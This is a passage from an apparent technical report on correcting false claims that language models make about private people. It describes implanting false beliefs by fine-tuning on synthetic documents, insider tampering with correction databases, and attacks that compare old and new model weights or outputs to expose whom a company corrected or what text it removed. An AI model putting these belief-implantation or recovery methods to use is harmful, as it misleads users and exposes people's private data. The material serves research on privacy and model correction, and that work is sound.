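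Defenders of this approach reply that a model's parameters harm people only through the answers they produce. Anna Berg loses a job because an employer reads a chatbot's claim that she is a fraudster. If no user can get that claim from the chatbot, the parameters that might have produced it do her no harm. The Hamburg authority's view that people's rights apply to a system's answers and not to its parameters gives this argument some legal support.

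The argument for correcting answers outside the model is convincing as long as every use of the model passes through the correction. It fails when someone runs a copy of the weights without the database. It is also weaker when the model's output is a judgement instead of a statement. If a school uses the model to rank applicants, a learned link between Anna Berg and fraud could lower her position without producing a sentence that a filter could catch. A retrieval override might still help, because the system could use the name on her application to find her entry in the database.

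The database creates its own risk. Singh warns that someone with access to such a database could insert false claims as quickly as staff insert true ones, and could easily hide the change unless the company deliberately logs edits. The company therefore has to guard the database as carefully as the model's weights.

The objection matters little when a model invents a conviction, because the model may not have stored anything false. If the model instead learned the charge from a news report, the company can correct the answers immediately and leave the report out of the next training run.

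## Whether a correction has to contain the true fact

The database entry suggested for Anna Berg contains a denial of the conviction and an instruction to give no reason for her departure, but it doesn't mention her illness. If a correction like this is enough, the company never has to learn her diagnosis, which removes most of the danger of exposing it. But a model without the true fact may go back to the false claim or make up another.

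How well a denial works depends mainly on whether the model reads it in a prompt or trains on it.

### Training a model on a denial

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from documents that contain a false claim labelled as false. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python programming textbook. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true, much as Slocum and colleagues had done. They added several sentences to the start and end of every document, warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim.

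To measure belief, the researchers asked each model 50 questions of four types. Some were open and some asked the model to fill a gap in a sentence. Others tested whether the model was doing more than repeating the documents. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model was given | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
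| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference in training, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect and found it in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. When the documents described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief in it still rose from 12% to over 97%.

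Slocum and colleagues had already found something similar when they put a disclaimer at the top of each training document. The disclaimer weakened the models' belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge. The models still learned the plausible claims, even though they could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias in training towards solutions in which the claim is true. They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on the documents with warnings and on 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as a model that believed the claim, so a model can fit the documents without believing it. They then removed the questions and continued training on the documents, and the model's belief in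 the claim rose quickly. The experiment shows that the disbelieving solution is unstable, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

For Anna Berg, this means a document refuting the conviction could teach a model that she was convicted. An article that describes the chatbot's accusation at length and then calls it false has much the same structure as the documents in the experiment. So does an old news report with an editor's note at the top saying that prosecutors dropped the charge. The note should help a chatbot that fetches the page, because the model then reads it in the prompt, but it may not help a model that trains on the page. In rough early checks that they left out of the paper, the researchers found models that repeated the conclusions of retracted scientific papers, even though the same models could report the retraction when asked about the study itself. Training on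 copies of the papers from before the retraction could also explain this.

Adding the true version of events would put Anna Berg's diagnosis in the training data and, at the rate in the experiment, still leave the accusation in two out of five answers. A plain denial such as "Anna Berg has no fraud conviction" works far better and reveals nothing about her health.

Even that sentence has a side effect. The 7% result came from a claim about Brennan Holloway, an invented person. The model had no prior information about him, so he is the closest match to Anna Berg. After training on documents saying that Holloway was not a dentist, the model said the same when answering open questions but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill a gap. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an association between the name and the profession. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words related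 to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. A model trained on denials about Anna Berg might answer direct questions correctly and still associate her name with fraud when it ranks job applicants.

The experiment used only six main claims and fine-tuned each model on many documents about one of them. In pretraining, a few articles about Anna Berg would be mixed with billions of other texts. Models also learn from novels in pretraining without generally treating the plots as real. The results therefore probably overstate the harm a single refuting article would do. They apply more directly to a company that fine-tunes a model to correct it.

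### A denial in the prompt

A denial is safer in the prompt, but the company should include only the denial, not the story it refutes. Belief in the documents' claims rose from 2.5% before the model read them to 15.3% after, even though the documents carried warnings.

Current models also handle negation unreliably. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

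When the models did change their answer, they nearly always chose another from the same category, such as a different city instead of Madrid. The researchers traced this to two processes inside the models, one that suppresses the original answer and one that promotes a preferred alternative of the same type. If something similar happens with a denial, a chatbot told only that Anna Berg has no fraud conviction might suggest that she left over a different offence. The instruction to give no reason for her departure is meant to prevent this. However, the study tested negated questions, and a correction that plainly states a fact may be easier to follow.

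A persistent user may also talk the model out of a correction. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept facts from a marked block in the prompt. They kept to those facts better than a model without that training, but still gave them up after several rounds of argument. The supplied facts were false, so the model's own knowledge supported the person arguing. A correction denying Anna Berg's conviction should therefore hold better if the model invented the conviction, and so has little knowledge that contradicts the correction, than if it learned of the charge from news reports.

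Even a denial that works perfectly links her name to the accusation. The company can reduce this harm by having the chatbot use the denial only when the user brings up fraud or a criminal record. Other users would get no reason for her departure.

### How much a denial gives away

A denial can also reveal the true fact, depending on how many alternatives there are. If someone knows only that a birthday is one of 365 equally likely dates, ruling out one date gives them log₂(365/364), or about 0.004 bits of information. If there are only two equally likely possibilities, ruling out one gives them log₂(2/1), or one bit, which is enough to identify the answer.

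Magnussen and Böhme give the example of a model that wrongly infers that a woman called Alice is a mother. The denial "Alice is not a mother" reveals the true fact, which Alice may not want strangers to know. Denying that someone is pregnant or has a particular infection also reveals the truth. For such claims, a withdrawal is the only correction that keeps the truth private.

Repeated denials can also reveal a fact that has many possible values. If a chatbot denied every wrong birthday that a user suggested but declined to comment on the right one, the user could find the date by elimination. Anna Berg's denial carries little risk of this kind, because most people have no fraud conviction and ruling one out reveals almost nothing about why she left.

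### Declining to answer about private people

A company can also train its models to decline more questions about private people. This could stop many false statements before anyone has to complain. It wouldn't single Anna Berg out, since the chatbot would treat her former colleagues the same way.

Magnussen and Böhme suggest two ways to do it. Developers could fine-tune a model to refuse questions about people who aren't famous, or they could penalise wrong answers about people more heavily in post-training. The effect of a penalty is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p then scores, on average,

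p − c(1 − p)

by answering, so answering pays only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9 points, it should be more than 90% sure. Developers could use the lower penalty for questions about rivers and the higher one for questions about people.

Having a model decline when it is unsure would mainly prevent guesses, but confidence is a bad guide to what should stay private. Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 personal attributes of ordinary EU residents, including hair colour, languages and sexual orientation. A model that declines only when unsure could still state someone's sexual orientation, so it also has to decline on sensitive topics.

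The main drawback is the loss of correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents before answering, measures how often a model declines questions it can't answer and how often it attempts those it can.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% (35.7% before training) | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% (57.0% before training) | 42.7% |
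| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% |

The first three were specially trained to decline to answer. Gemini did as well as Abstain-R1 without that training and attempted more of the answerable questions. The benchmark's conclusion is that such training makes models better at one of the two goals only by making them worse at the other. The Trust-Align models also weren't consistently more accurate on the questions they attempted.

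Part of their loss arises because Trust-Align teaches a model to decline whenever the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. The stricter rule makes sense for private people. GPT-4o rarely got even their occupations right, so a chatbot that never answers such questions from memory loses few correct answers. It could still answer from a page it has fetched, which would keep Martin Bernklau's journalism available to readers. But the rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from misreading his articles and describing him as the offender instead of the reporter.

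*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports more favourable results for its own model. Training rewarded the model for declining unanswerable questions and for correctly explaining why they couldn't be answered, and it still did well on answerable ones. Such explanations are generally useful but risky in Anna Berg's case, because "I can't discuss her medical history" reveals that the answer is medical.

Developers can't assume that a model trained to decline questions will still do so in new settings. In an experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model correctly declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend keeping the instruction in the prompt that precedes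 every conversation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that further fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to decline, so a company would need to retest that ability after each update.

### A less specific truth

A correction can be vague but still true. For example, the chatbot could say that Anna Berg left "for personal reasons". This gives users an answer, leaves less room for invention than a bare denial and doesn't mention cancer.

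Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed a method that does this automatically for claims a model is unsure about:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too.
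4. It picks the most specific version that passes the threshold and rewrites the answer around it.

A model unsure of the exact day the aviator Amelia Earhart was born could give only the month or the year. Goren and colleagues tested this method with five models on biographies of 183 notable people. They compared error rates across different amounts of retained detail. The method did 20.7% better on average than deleting the uncertain claims, and 35.6% better with GPT-5.2.

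The method is meant for reliability, not privacy, and it would be dangerous to apply it to the accusation. A less specific version of "left after a fraud conviction" is "left after legal trouble", which is still false and damaging. The vaguer statement has to start from the true reason. Anna Berg can write it herself, so the company doesn't need to know the details, but it then has to take her word for it.

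Goren and colleagues also define how much information a claim contains, which gives a rough idea of how much a correction would disclose:

I = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of people in all)

Scores range from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits only one person. In the paper's example, "born in England" scores 0.28 and "born in London" scores 0.39. For Anna Berg, suppose 10,000 teachers have left their posts, 5,000 of them for personal reasons of some kind, 600 for health reasons and 40 for cancer treatment.

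| Statement | Information |
|---|---|
| She left for personal reasons | 0.08 |
| She left for health reasons | 0.31 |
| She left for cancer treatment | 0.60 |

The measure counts how far a statement narrows the possibilities, but not how sensitive it is. "Health reasons" is much vaguer than the diagnosis, but an employer can still learn from it that she has been ill. "Personal reasons" avoids that. But people also use that phrase to cover up a dismissal, so a reader who has already seen the fraud claim may take it as confirmation, and needs the denial too.

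### Which errors need the true fact

Whether a correction can leave out the true fact depends on the kind of error. The table gives the answer for each of the eight kinds that Magnussen and Böhme distinguish.

| Kind | Can a correction leave out the true fact? |
|---|---|
| Fact | Yes. The chatbot can deny an invented crime or stop mentioning it |
| Role | Only if it stops connecting the person with the event |
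| Relation | Usually. It can deny that someone was an organisation's treasurer without describing the real connection |
| Identity | Yes, but it may need another detail to tell the two people apart |
| Time | Often. It can mark old information with a date, but can't supply a current or exact date without knowing it |
| Location | Usually. It can name a larger area or no place at all |
| Context | Only if it drops the quotation or event. Otherwise it has to give the real setting |
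| Inference | Yes, by withdrawal. A denial may reveal the truth |

Some inferences have no true fact to replace them. One of Magnussen and Böhme's examples is the statement that a man called Bob is cruel, when nothing is known about his character. The right correction is for the model to stop saying it.

Errors of role and context are the hardest to fix without stating the true fact, but that fact is often public already, as in Bernklau's case. For an error of identity, the detail needed to tell two people apart can be fairly harmless. An occupation is enough to distinguish the actor Michael Jordan from the athlete of the same name, but two teachers called Anna Berg in the same town would be harder to tell apart.

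A correction has to contain the true fact, even a private one, when a service needs to use that fact. If a pension provider's assistant has the wrong birth date for a customer, telling it only that the date is wrong won't let it work out when her pension starts, and the correct year alone may not be enough. The provider needs the exact date, but it can keep it in the customer's record and let the assistant look it up for her or for authorised staff. It has no reason to train the date into a model, and a general chatbot doesn't need the date at all.

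## Whether changed weights reveal who was corrected, and who else is exposed

Knowledge editing and unlearning both leave two versions of the model, one from before Anna Berg's complaint and one from after. Comparing them can show that the company changed something about her, even if the new version never mentions her health. The comparison can also expose people who never complained.

### How an edit points to its subject

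In the toy example, Anna Berg's key is (0.6, 0.8), and the ROME edit adds a matrix ΔW with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). ROME makes each row by multiplying her key by one of the numbers in r, the difference between the new and old values, so every row lies along the same line as her key.

ΔW is the new weights minus the old ones. A person's score is how closely their key lines up with the rows of ΔW, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line. In the toy case every key has length 1, so the score comes from multiplying each number in the key by the matching number in the first row and adding the results.

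- Anna Berg, with the key (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.
- The colleague with the key (1, 0) scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The colleague with the key (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

The new answer affects only r, which sets the length and sign of each row. So the rows would still lie along the same line if the edit wrote in a denial or taught the model to decline the question. Either edit keeps her diagnosis out of the weights but reveals her name just as clearly.

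In a real model, C is not the identity matrix, so it tilts the rows of ΔW away from the key. Multiplying ΔW by C undoes the tilt. This doesn't require the company's copy of C, because C only summarises how the model represents ordinary text. In experiments on recovering edits, Sun and colleagues found that estimating C from 100 text samples worked about as well as estimating it from 100,000.

When a company edits many facts at once, each row is a mixture of all the keys. The number of independent directions among the rows normally equals the number of edits, so the comparison also shows how many facts the company changed. A person's score is then the share of their key that lies within those directions.

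### Finding the people behind real edits

Sun and colleagues tested this on three open models, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 10, 50 or 100 edits at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then scored 2,000 candidate subjects and picked the highest scorers. They recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. For single edits with ROME, they identified the right subject every time.

They also tried a weaker method that uses only the models' outputs. They gave both versions the same simple prompt about each candidate and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on CounterFact, the test set of inserted false facts.

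| Edits made at once | Subjects found from the weights | From outputs, after MEMIT | From outputs, after AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| 50 | 99% | 79% | 52% |
| 100 | 99% | 68% | 45% |

Larger batches make the outputs harder to interpret because the effects of the edits overlap. They hardly affect the comparison of weights.

The next step is to find out which fact changed. An edit makes the model unusually sure of one answer, so the company probably edited the question where the model's certainty rose most. Anyone who knows the subject and the question can then ask the old version for its original answer. After batches of 100 MEMIT edits, the original answer was among the top 20 guesses for 74% to 81% of the CounterFact edits, depending on the model, and was the first guess for about a third. On a second dataset, of questions instead of unfinished sentences, it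 was among the top 20 for 42% to 65% of edits.

If the company had used the edit to remove a secret, the original answer would be that secret. In Anna Berg's case, it is the false conviction. An employer who already suspects something about her can get her diagnosis by asking the new version. The comparison also lets someone who suspects nobody in particular check a long list of names and find everyone whose information the company has corrected.

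The method has four requirements:

- both versions of the weights
- the editing method and its settings
- an estimate of C
- lists of candidate names and questions that include the right ones.

The requirement for a list of names is easier to meet because the list can be very long. Sun and colleagues expanded theirs from 2,000 names to 10 million, using names from a film database, and still recovered at least 93% of the subjects. A staff directory would be far shorter than that.

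The tests probably make the danger look greater than it would be for Anna Berg, for two reasons. First, the subjects are mostly well known, so their keys are distinctive. If several women share her name, a match would show that the company had changed something about an Anna Berg, but not which one. Second, the two versions differed only by the edits. If the company also trained the new version in other ways, those changes would mix with the edit and could hide it.

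### Hiding an edit among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that tilts the rows of ΔW towards the keys of other, unrelated subjects, called decoys. For a single edit, it replaces the key k in the update with a mixture of k and a decoy's key d:

k̃ = k + α(‖k‖/‖d‖)d

ΔW = r k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k)

The double bars again stand for length, and α sets how strong the decoy is. Multiplying this ΔW by k still gives r, so the edit changes the answer about the right person as intended.

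Suppose the company uses the colleague with the key (1, 0) as a decoy and sets α to 1. The mixture is (1.6, 0.8), and the rows of ΔW become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Anna Berg and her colleague both score 0.89, so the comparison doesn't show which of them the company corrected. With α at 3, the colleague scores 0.98 and Anna Berg only 0.76.

This harms the colleague. The original edit changed her value by 60% as much as Anna Berg's. That figure rises to 100% with α at 1 and 129% with α at 3. The chatbot may then make false statements about her, and anyone who compares the versions will suspect that she was the one who complained.

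The experiments on real models show the same trade-off. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the average rank of the true subjects among the 2,000 candidates was 51, almost the best an attacker could do. With α at 5, it was 394, and the edits worked as well as before. The method that uses only outputs then found 3% of the subjects instead of 66%. But the share of correct answers about the decoys fell from 51% to 36%, and with AlphaEdit from 52% to 22%. At higher values of α, the edits began to fail, and AlphaEdit's success rate was 46% with α at 7.

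A rank of 394 is also far from anonymous, because random guessing would give an average rank of about 1,000. Single edits are even harder to hide. With α at 5, the true subject of a ROME edit ranked about 13th on average, so someone looking for Anna Berg would have a shortlist of around a dozen people.

The decoys in these tests are real people, which is hard to justify when the purpose is to correct false statements about a person. Invented decoys would harm nobody, but they wouldn't appear on an attacker's list of real teachers, so they would probably divert less suspicion from her.

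### What retraining gives away

Retraining without the article about Anna Berg leaves no such pattern, because a fresh training run changes nearly all the weights. However, *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that retraining can still make the removed text easier to recover for someone who has both the old and new models.

The reason is that the removed text is the main thing the old version learned and the new one didn't. A word from that text becomes less probable after the removal, while words the model learned elsewhere stay about as probable as before. The size of the drop is therefore a clue. Wu and colleagues combine the two probabilities into a score:

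score = (probability before)^w / (probability after)^(w − 1)

The weight w sets how much the drop counts. If w is 1, the score is the old version's probability. A higher w suits a model that had only weakly learned the removed text, because it amplifies a small difference.

Suppose the removed article said that Anna Berg was charged with fraud, and both versions continue the words "Anna Berg was charged with". When w is 2, the scores are as follows.

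| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30²/0.05 = 1.8 |
| theft | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40²/0.50 = 0.32 |

The old version alone would have continued with "theft". The comparison puts "fraud" first, which is what the article said.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two older open models on several small datasets, then repeated the training without a tenth of the data. They gave the models the beginning of each removed passage, or the question for the fictitious authors, and counted how often the method reproduced the rest exactly.

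| Removed text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Facts about fictitious authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Facts about fictitious authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

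They also tested invented patient records, each with a name, a date of birth and a doctor's notes. The old version alone revealed 14% of the removed records, and the two versions together revealed 21%.

Retraining still protects people well against anyone who has only the new version. Someone who kept the old version could already extract some of the removed text, and the removal let them recover more. These models were also trained with two or three passes over a small dataset. One local news report among billions of pretraining texts would leave a much fainter trace.

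The information an attacker could recover about Anna Berg is also less serious than after a substitution, because the article contained a false or outdated charge and her diagnosis was never in the training data. The attacker could recover the charge she had asked the company to remove, along with evidence that she asked. If the model invented the conviction, there is nothing to recover.

Mixing in other changes gives only a little protection. Wu and colleagues added unrelated text to the second training run, up to ten times as much as they had removed. The method recovered slightly less, but still clearly more than could be recovered from the old version alone.

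### People who never complained

The risks described so far fall on the person who asked for a correction. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied the effects on other people. They took email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed company's emails, and inserted each one once into encyclopedia text. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the text and gave it 25,000 unrelated prompts to see which addresses it produced.

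The model didn't produce some addresses just after training on them, but did after training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses in their settings. Text containing a similar name usually triggered it. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the names in 177 of these addresses and repeated that stage of training, the model no longer produced 167 of them.

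They also trained a series of models on growing numbers of addresses. Every training set included the first tenth of the addresses, but the model trained on the full set leaked more than seven times as many addresses from that tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone.

This is another reason not to correct Anna Berg's record by fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents about her. Repeating her name that often might help the model reproduce details about other people called Anna or Berg.

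Removing data can have a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues deleted from the training data every address the model had produced, then retrained it from the same starting point. Given the same prompts, it produced addresses it hadn't produced before. They had to repeat this four times before new addresses stopped appearing. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also brought out new ones. Chance alone can change which addresses a retrained model produces, so they compared the results with five models retrained on the full data. The models trained after a removal produced more new addresses every time.

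The original model already gave the newly exposed addresses unusually high probability, so they were close to the threshold. Earlier work on image classifiers found the same thing and called it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorized data exposes the next. If the company removes an article about Anna Berg, a model may become slightly more likely to repeat something about another teacher.

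These experiments mainly used one small, old model and tested only email addresses. The model may also have constructed some of the addresses from people's names, as Luo and colleagues found for other models. A sentence about why someone left a job is harder to produce by chance.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, studied membership inference, which needs no memorized text. They trained image classifiers, removed some of the pictures and retrained. A standard attack then correctly identified more of the remaining pictures as training data, with the share rising from 72% to at least 83% on one dataset. They attribute this to the model fitting the remaining pictures more closely when there are fewer of them, which makes them easier to distinguish from pictures that were not in its training data.

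They also used both versions of a small language model to sort sentences into three groups: removed, still in the training data and never in it. After retraining, the method was right 74% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. But this model had badly overfitted, classifying 99% of its training sentences correctly and only 46% of new ones. When neither version of an image classifier had overfitted much, the same method was right as little as 38% of the time. The result is therefore more of a concern for small models that a school or hospital trains on its own records than for a large general chatbot.

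### A proof that deletions can expose those who remain

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that the problem can arise even when the retraining is perfect. Their simplest examples don't involve a language model. Suppose a school publishes statistics on sick leave for five teachers, who took 2, 5, 9, 30 and 80 days, and the teacher who took 80 days is Anna Berg.

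If the school publishes the total both before and after her record is deleted at her request, the figure falls from 126 days to 46. The deletion therefore lets anyone who saw both totals work out that she took 80 days.

If the school publishes the median, it is 9 days before her deletion. Four records remain afterwards, and the school publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is 5. That is the exact figure for another teacher, who had not requested any change.

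An exact median reveals one person's figure even without a deletion. In the paper's main theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that deletions can also expose records in a task that a system can perform once with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any output. For this task, someone who controls a few of the records can have them deleted one at a time and reconstruct almost all the other records from the updated answers. The attack works against every system that answers as a freshly retrained one would. The number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

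The proof relies on the noise a system adds to make its answers differentially private. The task has a long list of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of special marker records determines which part of the list the system answers. The noise is enough to protect everyone while the system answers one part. As the markers are removed, the system has to answer one part after another about the same people, and the answers together reveal the data.

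Cohen and colleagues designed this task for the proof, and nobody trains a chatbot to perform it. The theorem shows that making a model behave as if it had never seen Anna Berg's data doesn't guarantee anyone else's privacy, so a company would need to show separately that other people are safe. It doesn't show that removing an article about her would expose her colleagues.

They propose a different requirement, which they call undeleted-safe:

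Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ))

D is the original data, A(D) is the system's first output, and y₁ to yₖ are the deleted records. The right-hand side is the full series of outputs, including the one after each deletion. Sim is a procedure that receives only the first output and the deleted records. If it can produce a series that looks the same, the updates reveal nothing more about the people who remain than the first output and the deleted records already do.

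The total passes this test, because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted figure can subtract one from the other. But nobody could work out the other teacher's 5 days from 9 and 80, so the median fails.

The requirement deliberately leaves out the person who asks for the deletion. Cohen and colleagues argue that she can weigh the risk and decide for herself. That is reasonable for someone who wants an old photograph removed, but less fair to Anna Berg, who has to choose between leaving a false criminal record in place and leaving a trace of her complaint.

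### Who can compare two versions

Anyone can compare an open-weight model with its earlier version. People download such models and often keep old copies, for example because they have fine-tuned them, and the company can't recall those copies when it publishes a corrected version. Such a comparison would therefore seem to be among the means that authorities must consider under the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity.

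Users of a hosted model never see its weights, so only staff, contractors and intruders can recover the edited subjects with near-perfect accuracy. A company that repeatedly applies corrections to a clean copy has to keep that copy and should guard it as closely as the list of complaints.

Users of a hosted model can compare its answers before and after a correction only if the old version remains available or they saved the earlier answers. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who had already tried to extract data might have kept the old probabilities. This is more likely to have happened to a person someone was already watching than to a randomly chosen teacher. Many services return only text, which makes the comparison harder but still possible. In the three-way test by Fu and colleagues, returning only the language model's final choice, without its probabilities, lowered the success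 rate from 74% to 66%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the same comparison to check that an update contains the corrections a company says it made and nothing else. The regulator could do this with confidential access to both versions, so this benefit doesn't justify leaving the changes traceable by the public.

### What batching changes

Applying requests in batches hides the date of each complaint. How much else it hides depends on the method and on who is looking.

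Batching edits helps hide who was corrected in a hosted model, but gives almost no protection in an open-weight model. The subject of a single edit can usually be identified even from the model's outputs. When ROME edits were made one at a time, Sun and colleagues identified every subject this way in five of their six combinations of model and dataset, and 80% of subjects in the sixth. With batches of 100 edits, the same approach missed between 4% and 57% of the subjects.

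The evidence on removals is less encouraging. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of data removed made little difference to how much of it they could extract, because their extraction method works on one passage at a time. Fu and colleagues found that removing more data made their three-way sorting more accurate, because the model's answers changed more.

Batching also delays the correction. If a chatbot keeps calling Anna Berg a fraudster for three months while the company waits for more requests, the harm to her is more certain than the harm from someone who might one day compare the old and new weights. The company would have to stop the false answer some other way while it waits.

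### What differential privacy can protect

Differential privacy uses the same inequality as approximate unlearning, but compares what outsiders see if a person's record or request is in the data with what they would see if it weren't. Exact retraining doesn't guarantee any limit on how much the two can differ.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the guarantee has to cover the whole series of releases, because even one deletion lets outsiders see the system before and after. Their definition requires that adding or removing any single operation, such as one person's deletion request, hardly changes the probability of any series of outputs. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, one operation can again raise that probability by at most about 10.5%. Adding a record and later deleting it counts as two operations, which together can raise it by at most about 22%.

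They also require the answers after a deletion to follow the same probabilities as if the record had never existed. For some tasks, such as totals and certain kinds of clustering, a system can meet both requirements with about the same error as one that only protects privacy. But a system that counts how many different values a dataset contains can't meet both without large errors, even on easy data. All of these tasks are very different from running a chatbot.

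The amount of error depends on whom the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that adds noise to a total once and then subtracts each deleted figure exactly. This protects everyone who remains, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. If the system must also protect the people whose figures are deleted, the error grows slowly with each round of deletions.

For neural networks, the usual method is to limit how much each training example can change the weights and to add random noise to every update. If Anna Berg appears in one news report, a model trained this way learns very little from it. The model is then unlikely to repeat the charge, and removing the report later leaves little to detect. The protection weakens if the report has many copies. With ε at 0.1 for each copy, one copy can make a given result at most 1.105 times as likely, but 20 copies can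 make it up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely. When engineers write a fact into tens of thousands of synthetic documents, a guarantee for each document gives that fact almost no protection.

Noise also makes models worse. In the language-model test by Fu and colleagues, training with ε at 5 reduced the three-way sorting to chance, but the model's accuracy on new sentences fell from 46% to 31%. With dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the sorting was still right 50% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell only to 42%. Wu and colleagues found that when they added enough noise to cancel the benefit of having both versions, their model was barely better than before it was trained on the news articles.

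Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, likewise warn that simply adding differential privacy to unlearning can ruin a model. They instead train the model to keep as little as possible of each input beyond what the task needs. This made deleted images of handwritten digits much harder to reconstruct and reduced accuracy by 1.5%. But recognising a digit requires very little of the original image, while a chatbot has to keep a great deal of detail to be useful.

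Even without these drawbacks, differential privacy could not conceal a successful correction of a well-established false answer. Suppose the chatbot gave the fraud conviction in 90% of its answers about Anna Berg's departure, and the correction reduces this to 1%. That answer is 90 times as likely without her request as with it. With δ at zero, ε would have to be at least 4.5 to allow this difference, and the guarantee would then be too weak to hide whether she made a request. The noise can protect her colleagues, but anyone who asks both the old and new versions why she left will see that the answer has changed.

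## Whether filters and correction records can be read from outside

If the company corrects its answers about Anna Berg with a filter or a stored record, the chatbot treats her differently from her colleagues, and anyone who can ask it questions can look for that difference. Such corrections look private because they leave the model's weights unchanged, so comparing copies of the weights from before and after reveals nothing about her.

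### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error anywhere in a prompt. People on Reddit and other sites then tried more names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five that still triggered the error after OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", and Entrepreneur got the same result with all five.

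| Name | Known reason for a block |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in April 2023 about an invented harassment accusation, but filed no lawsuit |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection official | Posted in 2023 about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
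| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None |
| David Faber, American news anchor | None |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Ars Technica concludes that the blocks were likely a response to complaints about false answers. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* calls this largely speculation, and reports that Zittrain had not complained and seemed to have no idea why his name was blocked. Mark Walters's name triggered no error, although he was suing OpenAI at the time. A block is therefore good but imperfect evidence of a complaint, and the absence of a block proves little about whether someone complained.

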